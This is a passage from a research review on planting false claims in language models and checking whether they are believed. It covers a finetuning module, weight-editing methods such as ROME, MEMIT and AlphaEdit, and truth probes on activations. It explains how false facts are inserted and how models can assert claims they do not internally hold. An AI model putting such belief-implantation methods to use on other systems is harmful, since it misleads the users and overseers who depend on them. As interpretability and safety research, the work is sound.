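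Models might also have learned to call any unfamiliar name fictional. Penman checked for damage to true knowledge by asking about real things connected with the invented subjects. The fiction module made almost no difference compared with ordinary finetuning. With the planted-test module, the model still scored 100% on general knowledge but 95% on questions about what was real, so it was applying the planted-test frame to a few real things. A stricter check would ask about invented people who never appeared in the documents, and about real people too obscure for the model to know.

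The adapters' weights are another reason to run that check. The largest factor by which an adapter could stretch a vector averaged 43 after training with Goggles and 3.5 without it, and nearly all of the adapter's strength lay in a single direction. One very strong direction might produce a general response such as "this is fictional" rather than knowledge tied to one claim. However, the models resisted the claims as well as before when Penman limited that factor to about 3.35 during training, so their resistance didn't depend on the direction being unusually strong.

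Penman's strict scoring catches some indirect belief, such as the dentist's invented opening hours. But Penman did not test the models on anything like Slocum and colleagues' smart oven task, Fermi estimates or four-turn debate, and did not apply truth probes to their activations. A model could pass Penman's questions and still recommend the dentist when it plans someone's move to Portland. The results are good evidence that Goggles teaches models to call a claim false when asked about it, but it is still unknown whether the models also treat the claim as false in their decisions and reasoning.

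One researcher obtained all these results, using only LoRA adapters on one model with eight billion parameters. Each new frame or adapter design needs about 190 more GPU-hours of training. A module can fail to apply its frame when the adapter's learning rate is lower than the one used in practice. The 656-step runs still worked at a tenth of the practice rate, perhaps because they had over thirty times as many steps as the short tests. Penman applied the module only to the planted documents and let ordinary text train the model as usual, so a developer would have to know which documents are false before training begins.

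## Editing the weights to replace or deny a fact

Finetuning trains a model on many documents that contain a claim, and researchers don't choose where in the weights the claim is stored. Weight editing is more targeted. Researchers choose one or a few matrices and calculate a change that should replace one stored fact with another. If this works as intended, the edit truly overwrites the original fact. Researchers can also run a simple test of denial by editing a model with a sentence that contains "not" and checking what it learns.

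### Finding where a model recalls a fact

The most widely used methods, called *locate-then-edit*, look for where a model recalls facts and then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the earliest, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle.

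Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. To find out which of these matter for recalling facts, the team ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they recorded all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which made the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one original activation at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

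Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers moves this information to the end of the sentence.

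### Writing a new association

ROME treats W, the second matrix of one of these MLPs, as a store of associations. The matrix receives a vector k, the *key*, which identifies the subject. It returns Wk, the *value*, which contains the information stored about that subject.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a new key and value. The key k* is the input to W at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over short random texts placed before the name. ROME then uses gradient descent to search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's normal output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

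ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v* for k* while disturbing the existing associations as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. For any other key k, this changes the output by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction equals 1 when k is the edited subject's key and is close to 0 when the two keys have little in common. An edit therefore affects a sentence more strongly when the sentence's subject closely matches the edited one.

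Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. It minimises

Σ_old ‖Ŵk − m‖² + Σ_new ‖Ŵk − m‖²

where m is the value that the matrix should return for key k. The first sum is the preservation term, which penalises changes to old associations, and the second penalises errors in the new ones. MEMIT thus only approximates each new association, whereas ROME requires it to hold exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between their objectives. The best change to the matrix is

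Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the new keys, and R is the gap between the values they should produce and the values they produce now. C₀ represents the old keys. Nobody has a list of these, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from sample text and multiplies it by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant protects old knowledge better but weakens the edit.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8, making a sixth of the required change in layer 3, a fifth of what remains in layer 4, and so on. After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

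AlphaEdit, a later method, protects old knowledge more strictly. According to Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, it projects each change onto directions orthogonal to the knowledge it should preserve. If P is this projection, then Pk = 0 for every preserved key, and

(W + ΔP)k = Wk

so the matrix returns the same value for that key as before.

### Editing a model with a denial

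All three methods make their change at the last token of the subject, where the activations can't reflect a later "not". The activations at "Darrieux" are identical in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", so an edit adds the same vector to both. The model can respond differently to the two prompts only if later layers combine that vector with "not" in the right way.

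In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared edits that assert a claim with edits that deny it. Before editing, the model gives French as the mother language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress. They edited the model with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not English". They then had each edited model complete the sentence after "is" and after "is not".

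They repeated this with nine editing methods, two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer, "English" in this example, after edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In the second and fourth columns of figures, either the edit or the query is negative and the other is affirmative, so a model that processed both correctly should rarely give the edited answer.

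| Dataset and method | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact, MEMIT | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| Multi-Counterfact, AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE, MEMIT | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
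| MQuAKE, AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| Wiki-Counterfact, AlphaEdit | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

The last column shows the results of edits that deny a fact. After an edit saying that Darrieux's mother language is *not* English, the model should still answer "French". On three of the four datasets, the model gave the denied answer between 73% and 87% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, edits with MEMIT led to the denied answer in 74% of cases on Multi-Counterfact and 91% on ZsRE, but only 44% on MQuAKE and 39% on Wiki-Counterfact.

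The way these methods search for a value explains this result. For the edit "is not English", the vector is optimised to make "English" likely after "is not". A vector that makes "English" likely in any sentence about Darrieux meets this goal, and the objective does not penalise the model for also producing "English" after "is". Finetuning on documents with warnings leaves a similar gap.

The effect on negated queries was much smaller on Wiki-Counterfact, where the models rarely produced the edited answer after "is not". But Liu and colleagues also compared probabilities, and found that the edited answer was still more likely than the original one in about 80% of these cases. The edit had therefore affected the negated sentences too, although the models usually produced some other answer.

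The results for negated queries are harder to interpret than those for denials, because language models might also ignore "not" when they complete sentences about facts they learned in training rather than through editing. An unedited model might say that Darrieux's mother language "is not French". Liu and colleagues' scores for this experiment cover only edited models, so it's unclear how much of the problem comes from editing. This is less of a concern for the last column, where the query doesn't contain "not" and the model knew the correct answer before the edit.

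### Judging the new claim true or false

The same team then asked models edited with the positive sentence whether the new claim was true or false. On three datasets, Llama labeled the claim true in 61% to 65% of cases after editing with MEMIT and in 66% to 77% after editing with AlphaEdit. On MQuAKE, it did so in about a third of cases with either method. Qwen's rates were lower overall, at 14% to 49% with MEMIT and 17% to 47% with AlphaEdit.

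After MEMIT edits on Multi-Counterfact, Qwen completed sentences with the new answer 93% of the time but called the resulting statements true only 37% of the time. A vector that makes a new answer such as "English" more likely doesn't help when the model can answer only "True" or "False".

These figures are probably somewhat too low, because Liu and colleagues left out claims that a model called true both before and after the edit but kept those it called true before and false after. Even so, a model that had learned the claim as a fact should have done much better, especially since the question contained the whole claim.

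### The original fact survives

If an edit mainly promotes a new answer, the model may still have the old one. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the old answer back by adding text to the prompt. For example, after editing a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president, they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the sentence the model had to complete. In other prompts, they repeated the old answer or added a Wikipedia summary about it. They call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer without such text but returns to the old one with it.

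With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer in 53% of test cases after MEMIT edits and 73% after AlphaEdit edits. With the question, it did so in 37% after MEMIT edits and 35% after AlphaEdit edits. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the team kept only test cases in which at least one of three editing methods had already failed in this way.

The added text also mentions the old answer, so the model could have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, the units that run in parallel in the attention part of each layer. When they switched off the most important heads in the later layers of a model edited with ROME, the probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, and the probability of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%. But attention heads can also copy words from a prompt,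 so this result doesn't show whether the model recalled the old answer or copied it.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered original answers without mentioning them in the prompt. In one example, an edit makes a model say Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The researchers trained a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros that sets some weights in an edited matrix to zero. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights and otherwise kept the model's behaviour close to that of the unedited model. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits and then tried it on 1,700 others.

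They did this for ROME and MEMIT in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases without the mask and in 68% to 82% of the new test cases with it. With the mask, their most likely answer also matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of the new test cases. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the masked layer.

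A mask can only remove weights, and the team hadn't trained it on these facts, so it probably didn't supply the answers itself. It may have learned to favour common answers to some extent, though, because the training and test facts shared the same ten relations and the 3,000 training facts had only 236 different original answers. Still, the simplest explanation is that the model had kept most of the original facts and the edit stopped it from using them.

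Holmov and colleagues also found that the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers responds to this signal much more than to the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited answers averaged 87% probability after ROME edits, whereas the original answers had averaged 4.5% before editing. The later MLPs processed the subject much as before. Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%, so the edits depended heavily on the weights that the mask removes.

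This is good evidence that edits don't overwrite the original fact, at least with ROME and MEMIT (the team didn't test AlphaEdit). It shows that the model has kept the information and can use it again once the edit is no longer in effect, but not that the edited model still treats the original fact as true.

### When the model sees both answers

Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 new answers into Llama 3 8B, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would choose the original answer or the new one. Some versions also offered "uncertain." The researchers call it *surface compliance* when the model writes the new answer in response to an open question but doesn't choose it from the list.

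The table includes two other recent editing methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. For the last column, the team also showed the model a passage that the unedited model had written from memory in favour of the original answer.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it despite a passage for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
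| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed what the model wrote much more than what it chose. AlphaEdit changed both, which is the strongest evidence for belief from any of these editing experiments. But a single passage in the prompt returned the model to its original answer almost every time. All the models tended to follow such passages, so some drop was to be expected. Oddly, though, the model edited with AlphaEdit then chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did.

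The new answers in this experiment were true. For example, the unedited model named "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit corrected this to John Russell Hind. False claims may be harder to implant. When Gu and colleagues edited the same models again with false answers, the models chose the false answer in 56.6% of cases with AlphaEdit but only about 8% with the other two methods. However, these models had just learned the true answers, so the two rounds aren't directly comparable.

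An edited model can even give both the new answer and the original one in the same reply. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, whose reply gave Rome as the location and then corrected it to Paris. They measured how often this happened, partly with questions that included both answers and asked for more detail about the subject. Llama 3.1 8B contradicted the new claim in 24% to 41% of cases after MEMIT edits and in 29% to 38% after AlphaEdit edits, depending on the set of questions.

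For comparison, the team forced unedited models to begin their replies with the false claim. Qwen 2.5 7B then contradicted it 95.6% of the time. Li and colleagues see this as proof that inserting isolated facts is bound to fail, but these models had no reason to believe the claim, and a model that knows a claim is false should correct it. The lower rates after editing suggest that an edit does more than make the model state the claim, but falls far short of making the model believe it.

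Qwen's rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6% when Li and colleagues included a story in the prompt to explain the change, such as an agreement to dismantle the tower and rebuild it in Rome. Universe contexts may help SDF for the same reason.

### Effects on related facts

If Darrieux's native language were English, other answers would have to change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these changes *ripple effects* and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The benchmark's six criteria, as listed in *RIPPLECOT* (2024), include logical consequences, questions that combine two facts, other names for the same subject, and facts that an edit should leave unchanged.

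Editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. Questions that combine two facts, or *two-hop* questions, were the hardest. For example, to answer which country Darrieux's mother language comes from, a model has to retrieve the edited fact and then use "English" to find the country, but the edit only trained it to produce "English" at the end of a sentence.

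Li and colleagues measured this on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that take two to four steps to answer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer that follows from the edit.

| Method | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| MEMIT | 10.3% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| Training with an explanatory story | 67.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |

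Qwen did better after editing, scoring 31.3% on two-step questions with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but its accuracy also fell below 20% on four-step questions.

The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a LoRA adapter rather than using a locate-then-edit method. The training is a form of in-context distillation in which the teacher has the story in its prompt. When they left out the story but kept the rest of the training, Llama's accuracy on two-step questions fell to 14.8%, about the same as with AlphaEdit. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 62.0%, but it contradicted the new claim in 54.4% of cases, up from 5.8%. Giving the model a reason for the change therefore seems to matter at least as much as where in the weights the change is made.

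*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) investigates whether gradient similarity predicts which related facts will change when one fact is edited. This idea resembles the gradient alignment hypothesis for tagged definitions.

### Do edited models believe the new claim?

Slocum and colleagues ran the same tests of belief depth on AlphaEdit as on SDF. Since AlphaEdit can only replace one object with another, they broke each universe context into single-sentence claims and had a language model rewrite each claim as such a replacement, for example changing the ideal cake-baking temperature from 350°F to 450°F. They tried several versions of the method and kept the one that worked best.

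AlphaEdit did poorly on both generality and robustness. The edited models often picked up one aspect or consequence of a claim but didn't connect it with the rest. They had trouble using the claims in downstream tasks, and their belief didn't hold up when the researchers challenged it. SDF succeeded on many of the same claims in the same 70-billion-parameter model, so those claims could be implanted. However, AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage because it wasn't designed for long stories with many connected parts.

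Of the five states, assertion without belief is usually the closest match for an edited model. The model gives the new answer to a direct question, but it often calls the same claim false, contradicts it in longer answers, and fails to reason from it. AlphaEdit's results on multiple-choice questions are an exception, which shows that some edits change more than the next word. Apart from Slocum and colleagues' work, most of this evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters.

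### Can an edit express that a claim is false?

The standard methods can't represent a denial. They work by making a chosen answer more likely, and "Darrieux's mother language is not English" doesn't provide one, since it would be equally true if the language were French, Spanish or Hindi. English is the only language the sentence names, so the edit makes "English" more likely. Editing the model with "is French" instead would at most strengthen the correct answer, without teaching the model anything about the claim that her mother language is English.

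Researchers could instead try to edit the weights so that the model labels the claim false. They would use the whole statement "Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English" as the subject and "false" as the object. The key would then come from the end of the statement, so it could depend on the statement's meaning. The value would promote "false" instead of "English".

Such a tag would probably work only when someone states the claim. If a user asked what language Darrieux grew up speaking, the key wouldn't match and the edit would have little effect. That might not matter for Darrieux, because the model already knows the right answer. But for an invented baking institute, the model would first have to learn what the institute recommends, then connect the verdict to that knowledge well enough to apply the verdict when setting an oven temperature.

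## Finding truth and falsehood in a model's activations

It is hard to attach the label "false" to a claim by editing a model, but the model may already represent the claim as false while reading it. Researchers look for this with a *truth probe*, a linear probe fitted to true and false statements. The probe's coefficients form a vector called the *truth direction*, and its output for a statement is called the statement's score. If a model represents the 450°F claim as false, the claim should get a low score even though the model can describe it in detail.

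### From unlabelled pairs to labelled statements

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced an influential early method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS doesn't need to know which statements are true. It pairs each question with both possible answers, such as "Do cakes bake at 450°F? Yes" and the same question with "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces

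(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe when both are near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Truth isn't the only property that meets these conditions. Whether most people believe an answer also flips when the answer changes from yes to no. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, the wording of the two answers, but that the next most prominent difference may be unrelated to knowledge.

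In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) instead used labelled statements simple enough that the model almost certainly knew which were true. They studied Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and much of the later research follows their procedure.

### Building a truth probe

Researchers start by writing true and false statements that are otherwise as similar as possible. Marks and Tegmark filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries. If the statements differ in other ways, a probe can learn those differences instead of truth. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on the answers in TruthfulQA using only six surface features, such as the number of words and negations. The classifier never saw the questions, but it told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time,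 mainly by counting negations.

The statements should also end in the same token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and read the activations at the period. Without the period, the last token is the answer itself, so the activations differ partly because "star" and "planet" are different words. The AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, should be 0.5 at the model's input, before any layer has processed the sentence. Without the period, it averaged 0.534.

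The next step is to choose which token and layer to read. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt about Toronto. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Replacements had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and period, and at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Information about the whole statement seemed to collect around the end of the statement, so they read the activations at the period, in layer 15.

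The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation vector of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

Logistic regression instead adjusts the direction until it predicts the training labels well. Marks and Tegmark point out that if another feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the direction away from that feature to separate the training statements more cleanly. The result may no longer be the direction the model uses. In their tests, the two methods classified statements about equally well, but moving activations along the difference of means had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true.

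Finally, researchers test the probe on topics it hasn't seen. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe for Qwen3-32B built from four sets of 354 statements, about cities and about Spanish words, with and without "not". On 200 other statements, in 15 finetuned versions of the model, it reached a median AUC of 0.96 out of 1. With the threshold set so that it labelled only 1% of false statements as true, it correctly labelled just half of the true ones. Such a probe is therefore better for comparing groups of statements than for judging a single claim.

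*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with over 40 datasets, adding different kinds of training data improved results on new tasks much more than adding more of the same kind.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Early probes often failed on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on statements like "Cakes bake at 350°F" could classify the correct statement "Cakes do not bake at 450°F" as false. This failure matters for studying rejection because a model that rejects the 450°F claim should represent its denial as true.

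Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They found them in several models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. A statement's activation vector is roughly

a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that kind. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction. The other vector, t_P, separates true from false too, but it changes sign when the statement contains "not".

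Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 1.2. True affirmative statements then lie at t_G + t_P from the average and false ones at the opposite point, so a probe trained on them learns the direction t_G + t_P. A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P, and its score is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44

The probe therefore classifies it as false. The table compares this probe with one that uses only t_G.

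| Statement | Truth | τp | Score, trained on affirmative statements | Score, general direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 350°F | True | +1 | 2.44 | 1 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | False | −1 | −2.44 | −1 |
| Cakes do not bake at 450°F | True | −1 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Cakes do not bake at 350°F | False | +1 | 0.44 | −1 |

The third column suggests what t_P might represent. Its value is +1 whenever the sentence mentions the correct temperature for cakes, even if the sentence is negated. Marks and Tegmark had proposed a feature of this kind, which they called "close association". A model could compute it by checking which words belong together and ignoring "not".

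Researchers find the general direction, t_G, by training on affirmative and negated statements together. The association part, t_P, cancels because the average of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is t_G.

Vicidomini measured the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked almost every negated pair in the wrong order. The general direction, t_G, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. Vicidomini also mixed both kinds of statement and looked for the most prominent difference without using polarity labels. The resulting direction was almost identical to t_P (a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction) and had little in common with t_G (0.16), so a search for the most prominent feature would have found association instead of truth.

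The problem is more serious at some layers than at others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for the larger share.

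This variation grows with the square of a direction's length, so in the example, a probe trained on affirmative statements should label negated statements backwards where t_P is longer, perform at chance where the two directions are equally long, and label them correctly where t_G is longer. Poulis and colleagues found reversed results in layers 4 to 10 and good ones in the middle layers. They conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing of a sentence, and that the model has mostly separated truth from association by the later layers.

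More capable models also seem to handle negation better. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B version they separated in the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise reports more consistent truth directions in more capable models, especially under negation.

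### Truth, plausibility and context

A probe that classifies negated statements correctly might still be detecting something other than truth, such as how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that for Llama 2 70B, the truth of affirmative statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability of the text, so a probe could succeed by detecting either. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe that classifies both kinds correctly can't just be detecting probability.

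Common belief is harder to rule out as an explanation. Nearly everyone who has a view on where Paris is gets it right, so statements like these can't separate truth from common belief. A direction fitted to them might respond to a widespread myth as it does to a fact. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the researchers accepted that the general direction could be a combination of other features, though it still worked on new topics, other sentence forms and more realistic situations.

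Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's score for a statement depends on the text before it. They gave models school science questions, followed by premises and a proposed answer. For a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, one premise was that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and another was that December falls in winter there. They labeled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt and measured the probe's score for the answer. The table gives the average scores in Llama 2 7B from a logistic regression probe that they had trained on questions without premises.

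| Text before the answer | Answer follows from the premises | Answer contradicts the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premises described as correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Premises described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Without premises, the average was 0.50. The premises were true, so a model relying on its own knowledge would ignore the word "incorrect", and the first column would stay at 0.78. A model that accepted the prompt's rejection of the premises would give these answers 0.50 or less. The actual score of 0.59 is between the two, but closer to the second.

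Schouten and colleagues also compared the OLMo 7B model with a version trained to follow instructions. In the later layers, the prompt's assertions had more influence on the instruction-trained version, even when they conflicted with the model's own evaluation. This may help explain why truth probes classified most of the claims in Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts as true. A claim can score highly because it fits the prompt, and the score would then be little evidence of whether the model believes the claim outside that prompt.

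Some of the influence of context is error. An unrelated premise changed this probe's score about 90% as much, on average, as a relevant premise did, and a string of random characters changed it slightly more than a relevant premise did. Training the probe on questions with premises reduced both effects to between 50% and 60% of the effect of a relevant premise. Researchers who compare a claim's score in two prompts should check how much an irrelevant sentence of the same kind would change it.

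Even so, the model seems to use the direction when it connects statements. When the team shifted a premise's activations in Llama 2 13B toward "false", answers that followed from the premise got lower scores, by up to about ten percentage points. However, the scores came from the same probe direction, not from the model's final answers.

Activations can also represent what someone else believes. Schouten and colleagues describe experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave models short stories in which a character might be mistaken. Linear probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true. So in a story about a baker who likes hot ovens, a probe might detect the baker's opinion of 450°F or the model's own, depending on the examples used to train the probe.

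Asking a model to judge a statement can greatly change the direction in its activations that a probe identifies with truth. Poulis and colleagues trained some probes on bare statements and others on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. The difference remained when they made both prompts end in the same token. A model may therefore represent the claim that cakes bake at 450°F differently when it is asked to judge the claim than when it only reads it, and a probe trained in one case may fail in the other.

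Probes also have trouble with harder statements. A probe trained on facts about single cities worked on two facts joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The model represented the truth of those statements to some extent, but in a different direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025) found a similar lack of transfer between tasks, which combining several probes didn't solve.

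Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones. This seriously limits their use in tests of rejection, where the claim may come up early in a long debate.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

An ordinary truth probe scores every statement, even one about an invented baking institute, so it can't show that a model doesn't know whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore adds a third class. It counts a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it, false if that knowledge supports its negation, and *neither* if it supports neither one. The false and *neither* classes roughly correspond to rejecting a claim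 and being ignorant of it.

They made the third class out of statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Standard probes did badly on these statements, even with an added procedure that let them abstain when uncertain. The probes often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence.

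Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also question reading only the last token. "The city of Riga is in" isn't true or false until the country appears, yet standard probes gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "city". Their method, sAwMIL, uses every token and learns which ones carry the signal. It trains one probe to separate true statements from the rest, another for false statements and a third for invented ones, then combines their outputs into three probabilities. It classified statements better than the standard probes and transferred better to new topics.

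These results show that the models distinguish invented names from real ones, but not yet that they represent not knowing something. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are also unusual strings of letters, and the models may be responding to that. A stricter test would use real but obscure towns. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

### How a truth direction could arise

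Nobody trains a language model to label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why it should have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the direction helps the model predict text. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model that detects one can assign a lower probability to the correct answer later in the text.

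They built a small artificial world to test this. Each training text had four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and attribute, for example "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a proportion ρ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model

−ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

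bits when it predicts the last token. This is 1 bit if half the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even with 99% true texts, a small transformer developed a truth direction. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but true and false texts became linearly separable only after about 7,500.

The team worked out how this happens in a simplified version of the model. When attention combines the subject and the attribute, the model adds the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the stated attribute. It also adds the subject that the stated attribute belongs to and subtracts the stated subject. These terms cancel for "France, Paris", but "France, Rome" leaves Paris − Rome + Italy − France, which has a squared length of 4 if the four vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1.

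The false texts leave remainders pointing in many directions, with the true texts in the middle, so no flat boundary can separate them yet. A normalisation step then divides each vector by its length. Suppose every vector has a common part of length 1. The true text's vector has a total length of 1, so its common part stays at 1, while the false text's vector has a total length of √5, so its common part shrinks to 0.45. A linear probe can now separate true from false by the size of the common part.

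This mechanism measures whether a text matches what the model remembers, which can differ from whether the text is true. We can extend the example to show this. If the model has no memory of either the subject or the attribute, nothing remains after the subtraction, and the text looks exactly like a true one. If it knows only the attribute, the squared length of the remainder is 2, and the common part is 0.58, between the values for true and false texts. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test unknown names, but a standard probe could go wrong on Staakess in this way.

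The evidence from real text is weaker. Annotators marked whether each event in 2,913 news articles was certain to have happened, and about 2.1% of the events counted as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event took place, so a true report that a bridge did *not* collapse contributes a "false" event. The figures therefore show that events that didn't happen cluster in the same articles, but not that false statements do.

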